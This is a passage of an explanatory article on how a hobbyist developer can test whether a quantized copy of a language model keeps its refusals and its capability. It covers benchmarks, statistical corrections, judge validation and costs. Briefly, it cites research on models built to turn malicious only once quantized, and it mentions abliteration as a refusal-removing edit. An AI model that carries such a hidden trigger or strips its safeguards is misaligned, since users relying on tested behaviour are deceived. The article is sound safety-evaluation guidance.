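Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. For one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's two ways of labelling refusals gave rates 65 percentage points apart, more than almost any change the study attributes to quantization. In *QuantiBias*, one judge rated 27.6% of a build's open-ended answers as biased and another rated 3.8%. The choice of prompts can also reverse the direction of a result, as it did for Yi-1.5-9B.

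Perplexity on ordinary text doesn't depend on these choices of judge or harmful prompts, which is part of its appeal, but it also can't settle which of the conflicting results applies to a given file. Where perplexity and refusals changed together, the likely reason is that the same general disturbance affected both. The two can change separately when an edit targets refusals in particular, as abliteration does. Kadadekar also cites Egashira and colleagues (2024), who built models that behave well at full precision and turn malicious once quantized. A user who makes a 4-bit copy of such a model in good faith would have no reason to expect trouble from a normal perplexity score.

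The developer has no particular reason to suspect sabotage, and because her copy's perplexity rose by less than 1%, rounding is unlikely to have wrecked it as it wrecked Qwen's working memory. Its refusals may well be intact. But everything she has measured is also compatible with a 3-point fall in refusals, like Yi's at 4 bits. She would have to count refusals to find such a fall, because another perplexity run would not reveal it, however long the text.

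## What an adequate test of a modified model requires

The developer needs about a thousand requests, three builds and several days to support a claim close to the one in her release note. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as checking whether the model did the right thing with a given input, so she has to test legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

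### Writing the claim first

No test can show that a model is "unchanged", so she needs claims with numbers in them. For example, at the file's default settings and compared with the original, the copy:

- refuses harmful security requests at most 5 points less often;
- refuses legitimate security requests at most 5 points more often;
- solves at most 3 points fewer of the programming tasks that people will use it for.

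A fall of 5 points means 50 more helpful replies per thousand harmful requests. If she couldn't defend that to her users, she should choose a smaller margin and accept the extra work. She doesn't need to correct for making three claims if she releases the copy only when all three pass, because a copy that breaks a limit will pass the test for that limit at most 5% of the time.

The developer should write down the claims, margins, prompts, settings and method of analysis, and date the document, before she sees any replies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes such preregistration as best practice. It also tells evaluators to adjust a test on one set of items and report results on another, and calls failure to do so "one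 of the most common and consequential mistakes". The developer could use 50 extra requests to find faults in her prompt format and judge, and leave the test requests alone until the final run.

### Choosing a thousand requests

She needs 600 harmful requests, 50 in each of 12 categories such as writing malware, stealing passwords and phishing. Each category should include borderline requests as well as blatant ones. It should also cover many topics, because rewordings of one request add little information. She also needs 400 legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones. System hardening and malware analysis are good subjects for these, since Campbell and colleagues found that models often refuse to help with them.

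Testing the same number of requests from each category gives every category equal weight in the overall rate. A tester who expects half of the harmful requests to be about malware should give that category half the weight when calculating the rate.

She can take many of the requests from existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Legitimate look-alikes | Main drawback for her test |
|---|---|---|---|
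| CyberSecEval 2 (Meta, 2024) | 1,000 | 750 | Many requests are variations on the same templates |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | None | Only ten requests per category, few of them about security |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Short, simple requests, few of them about security |
| HarmBench (2024) | 400 in text form | None | A quarter concern copyrighted material |
| AILuminate (MLCommons, 2024) | About 24,000, half of them secret | None | Hacking is only part of a broad category of non-violent crime |

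CyberSecEval fits her purpose best because it covers both harmful and legitimate security requests. Later versions mainly added tests of skill, such as patching flawed code, so the version matters. She should take only one or two requests from each template. SORRY-Bench is useful for an overall rate, but ten refusals in one of its categories are no better evidence about that category than her original ten prompts were. HarmBench's copyright requests have little to do with security, and Larsen found that models answer them very inconsistently.

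XSTest can also miss a rise in over-refusal. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more legitimate requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but its refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe requests fell by 0.4 points, a change well within chance. The developer's legitimate test requests should therefore resemble her harmful ones in style as well as subject.

Companies may also have trained their models on public lists. Both builds share that training, so it doesn't favour either of them, but a model trained to refuse a particular request will probably keep refusing it after minor damage. DualChem, a newer benchmark that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, avoids this problem by keeping its questions private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions, as many as the developer's harmful set, but they are about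 chemistry. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, and models answered most of them even when they recognised that the information could be misused. The developer could likewise write a few hundred borderline requests herself and keep them private.

### Nine thousand replies

The tester runs three builds: the original, a 4-bit copy and an 8-bit copy. Each build answers all 1,000 requests three times with different seeds, for a total of 9,000 replies. The 8-bit copy serves as the null build, showing how much harmless rounding changes the answers. Comparing the original's three runs with one another shows how much random sampling changes them.

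She should test all three builds with the software, system prompt and temperature she expects her users to have. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit build of a 70-billion-weight Llama in vLLM, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The same build did much better in other software, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. A test in vLLM would have misled people who used the other software, and vice versa. The Network warns about such bugs, and about faulty chat formats and quantization, and suggests comparing results with published scores. That comparison would reveal a collapse like Llama's, but not a shift of a few points.

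For each request, she calculates the share of the three replies that were refusals, subtracts the original's share from the copy's, and averages the differences. The sample size for harmful requests is still 600, not 1,800, because three replies to one request are not three separate requests. Kübler and colleagues describe a permutation test for scores like these. For each request, it randomly swaps the original's and the copy's scores or leaves them alone, then recalculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as extreme as the real one.

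Suppose 10% of labels differ between single runs of the original and the copy, and 8% differ between two runs of the same build. With one run of each, the standard error of the shift on 600 requests is √(0.10/600), or 1.3 points. Averaging three runs of each build divides the part due to sampling by three, which lowers the standard error to √((0.02 + 0.08/3)/600), or 0.9 points. More runs cannot reduce it below about 0.6 points, because the remaining error comes from which 600 requests were chosen.

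That limit applies because her claim covers requests that she didn't test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its February 2026 report, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed list of questions from "generalized accuracy" on all questions like them. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals, so two models can differ significantly on the list without differing significantly in general. If the developer claimed only that the copy refuses these 600 requests as often as the original does, more runs could make her estimate as precise as she liked, but her users will send different requests.

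With a standard error of 0.9 points, a copy whose true refusal rate had fallen by 2 points would pass the 5-point test about 96% of the time, and one whose rate had fallen by 5 points would pass 5% of the time.

### Checking the judge

A language model can label the 9,000 replies, but the Network says that evaluators should check such a judge against human labels on a representative sample. The developer could begin with the first runs of the original and the copy. If the judge labeled their replies differently on 100 of the 1,000 requests, she would hand-label both replies to those 100 requests and to another 100 chosen at random from the remaining 900, for a total of 400 replies. She should read them one at a time in random order, without knowing which build produced each one, and preferably have someone else label them too. When she calculates rates from her labels, she should count each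 of the randomly chosen requests nine times.

She should also decide beforehand what to do if the judge does badly. Kaya measured agreement between the judge and the hand labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kaya had set a minimum of 0.60, but the judge scored 0.50 and 0.52 on two of the three models. The paper therefore relies mainly on the hand labels for that part of the study. Kaya had also planned to label another 100 pairs if the judge fell short, but did not. The developer may well need a second round of labelling, so she should leave time for it.

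### Twelve chances of a false alarm

She will also want to know whether the copy became less safe in any one category, but she can't learn much about that from 50 requests per category. Even if the copy refuses all 50, its failure rate in that category could be as high as 5.8%, by the same exact bound that gave 26% for ten requests.

Testing many categories also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and a tester runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, the tester divides 5% by 12 and counts a category as changed only if its p-value is below 0.42%.

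The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real changes. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10, and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the categories before it as changed. Suppose the three smallest are 0.10%, 0.44% and 2.0%. The thresholds are 0.42%, 0.45% and 0.50%, so the first two categories count as changed. Bonferroni would count only the first, because it compares every p-value with 0.42%.

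The easier thresholds still keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Suppose that k of the 12 categories have not really changed. Before its first false alarm, the method can have accepted only categories that did change, and there are 12 − k of those. The threshold at that point is therefore at most 5%/k. The chance that any of the k unchanged categories has a p-value that low is at most k times 5%/k, which is 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

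In Kaya's results, one 8-bit build of Llama, made with llama.cpp, helped with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than the original, with a p-value of 2.7%. This was the smallest p-value in a group of four comparisons, so it missed the corrected significance threshold of 5%/4, or 1.25%. Without the correction, it would have suggested that even the null build had changed. A different 8-bit build of the same model showed no significant shift on the same prompts.

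The correction makes tests on small categories even less sensitive. If she compares one label per request from each build, the copy has to lose at least eight refusals out of 50, with no gains, before a one-sided test gives a p-value below 0.42%. So the category tests will detect a collapse in one category but not a moderate decline. If she sees six losses and no gains on phishing, she should write and test a couple of hundred new phishing requests before announcing that the copy has a phishing problem. To show that refusals had fallen by no more than 5 points in every category, she would need about 250 requests in each, or 3,000 in all.

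### Testing capability and publishing the results

To test her third claim, she needs programming tasks like those her users will bring. If the flip rate is 10%, she needs about 690 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that an undamaged copy is within the 3-point margin. Running each task once on both the original and the copy adds about 1,400 replies to the 9,000. She can mark many of the answers automatically by running the code, which avoids most of the problems with judges.

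If she uses several benchmarks, she has to combine the results. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to do this:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark, so it works best when a model has got slightly worse at everything.
- The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the most significant fall and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one that large somewhere.
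- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the benchmarks into one, and is a compromise between the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant at 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though they found it was usually lower. By this rule, an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B counts as degraded even though its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The pooled test gave it a p-value of 21%, but the other two gave about 1.4% and 1.3%. The build may have lost some ability on one benchmark. But the study compared 17 variants with their originals, and neither low p-value would remain significant after a Holm correction across all 17. The developer should choose one method in advance.

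She should publish the counts as well as the rates. Suppose 1,590 of the original's 1,800 replies to harmful requests were refusals (88.3%), compared with 1,579 of the copy's 1,800 (87.7%). The change is −0.6 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.1 to +0.8, so the copy passes the first test. The original's rate is well below 100% because many of the new requests are harder than her first ten.

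The developer should list every request whose usual label changed and read the replies. Doing so can reveal whether most of the lost refusals concern one kind of attack or follow one turn of phrase, which the average doesn't show. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark design, recommends an error analysis. The Network also asks evaluators to keep complete records of the model's and the judge's inputs and outputs, along with the software version and settings. The developer can let others check her work without publishing dangerous replies. Kaya released the code, labels and prompt numbers but withheld the models' answers to harmful requests.

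### What official guidance covers

NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems.

The Network's guidance followed in July and builds on NIST's. It also recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, work out how many items they need, run each item several times and report the uncertainty. Each of these steps would have improved the developer's test. The guidance cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity. External validity means that the results also hold outside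 the test.

However, the Network's document is mostly about measuring what models can do. It explicitly excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, where the developer most needs help. Its advice on sampling and record-keeping still applies to her test, but it gives no threshold for an acceptable loss of refusals.

Even if she followed the guidance, her results wouldn't apply everywhere, either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about settings other than those tested. If someone connects her copy to a web browser and lets it run commands, her test of single replies won't show whether it behaves as the original would.

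### What a smaller test can support

All this may seem too much to ask of someone who makes model files in her spare time. The Network concedes that evaluators with few resources will have to set priorities, but leaves open which items should come first.

The computing costs little. At an average of 400 tokens each, 9,000 replies come to 3.6 million tokens. A home computer that generates 50 tokens a second would need 20 hours, or less if it handled several requests at once. If the judge processes 700 tokens per reply, including its instructions, the total is 6.3 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at $1 per million tokens and $63 at $10. Running the judge locally would cost only electricity.

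The larger burden is her own time. Hand-labelling 400 replies at half a minute each takes over three hours, and writing a thousand good requests at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. With existing benchmarks, she can avoid most of the writing, and she can reuse her requests for every later model. People who make these files could also share a set of prompts and the original models' replies. Each of them would then need to run only their own modified copy, provided they used the same software and settings.

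She can also do less and claim less:

| Test | What she runs | What she could write if it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 15 ordinary tasks, perplexity, 10 harmful and 10 legitimate requests | "The file works. It refused 10 of 10 harmful requests and helped with 10 of 10 legitimate ones." |
| Screening test | 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests, once each, on the original and the copy | "The copy refused 86 of 100 harmful requests and the original 88. On requests like these, it may refuse up to 7 points less often." |
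| Full test | 600 harmful and 400 legitimate requests, three runs of three builds, hand-checked labels, about 690 programming tasks | "At default settings, on harmful security requests like ours, the copy refuses at most 2.1 points less often than the original." |

The release note should say that the limits of 7 and 2.1 points have 95% confidence. The 7-point limit is based on the assumption that ten labels changed, with six losses and four gains. She would write similar sentences about legitimate requests and programming tasks.

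Every release should include the smoke test, which takes a few minutes, but its perplexity figure shows only that the file isn't badly damaged. Kaya's version of Llama with half the usual rounding error complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, yet its perplexity on harmless replies rose by only about 0.5%, less than the perplexity of the developer's model rose on Wikipedia.

The screening test uses 400 replies, which her computer could generate in under an hour, and has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 8 points. That seems a reasonable standard for a hobbyist whose file has a modest number of users. If she doesn't have time for this, she could publish an 8-bit copy instead, as Kaya recommends for people with enough memory. An 8-bit copy is less likely to have problems, but she couldn't claim to have tested for them.

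A company that serves a modified model to thousands of customers has the resources to run the full test. Someone whose model files get millions of downloads can run it too, perhaps with help. Lack of time is a good reason for a hobbyist to run a small test, but it doesn't justify making claims that require a large one.

### Shortcuts

A test can be shortened by leaving out items whose answers are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro nearly in half this way, but they had to run the original model ten times to find those items. Doing the same for the developer's 600 harmful requests would take 6,000 replies. Dropping half of the requests would then save only 2,700 replies, so the method is worthwhile only if she plans to test several copies.

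The method also works better for finding damage than for showing that there is none. The remaining items flip more often, so she would have to scale the shift down before comparing it with her margin. That scaling assumes nothing changed among the requests she dropped, but whether anything changed is what she is trying to find out.

Another approach is to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few well-chosen questions. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Polo and colleagues chose the questions using the answers of many earlier models. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, they estimated a model's score to within about 2 points on average. That is accurate enough to rank models roughly, but an error of 2 points could hide the change the developer is looking for.

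Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). Picking questions at random and fitting a simple regression beat most of the methods that chose questions carefully. All the methods relied on the new model resembling earlier ones, and they did much worse on models that were better than any seen before. A 4-bit copy will usually resemble its original, so its total score is easy to predict, but a prediction based on that resemblance could easily miss the few ways the copy differs.

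She could also stop the test early, but only under a rule she fixed beforehand. If she checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops when she finds one, she will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. Using a 1% level at each of the five checks keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%, but makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The same problem arises if she stops as soon as the interval falls inside her margin, because a bad copy then has five chances to pass.

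Stopping early to reject a copy is safer. She could decide in advance to abandon any copy that loses at least 20 more refusals than it gains in the first 100 harmful requests. This rule can only make it harder for a bad copy to pass, so she doesn't have to correct her final test for the early check. She may occasionally throw away a good copy, but she can make another in minutes.
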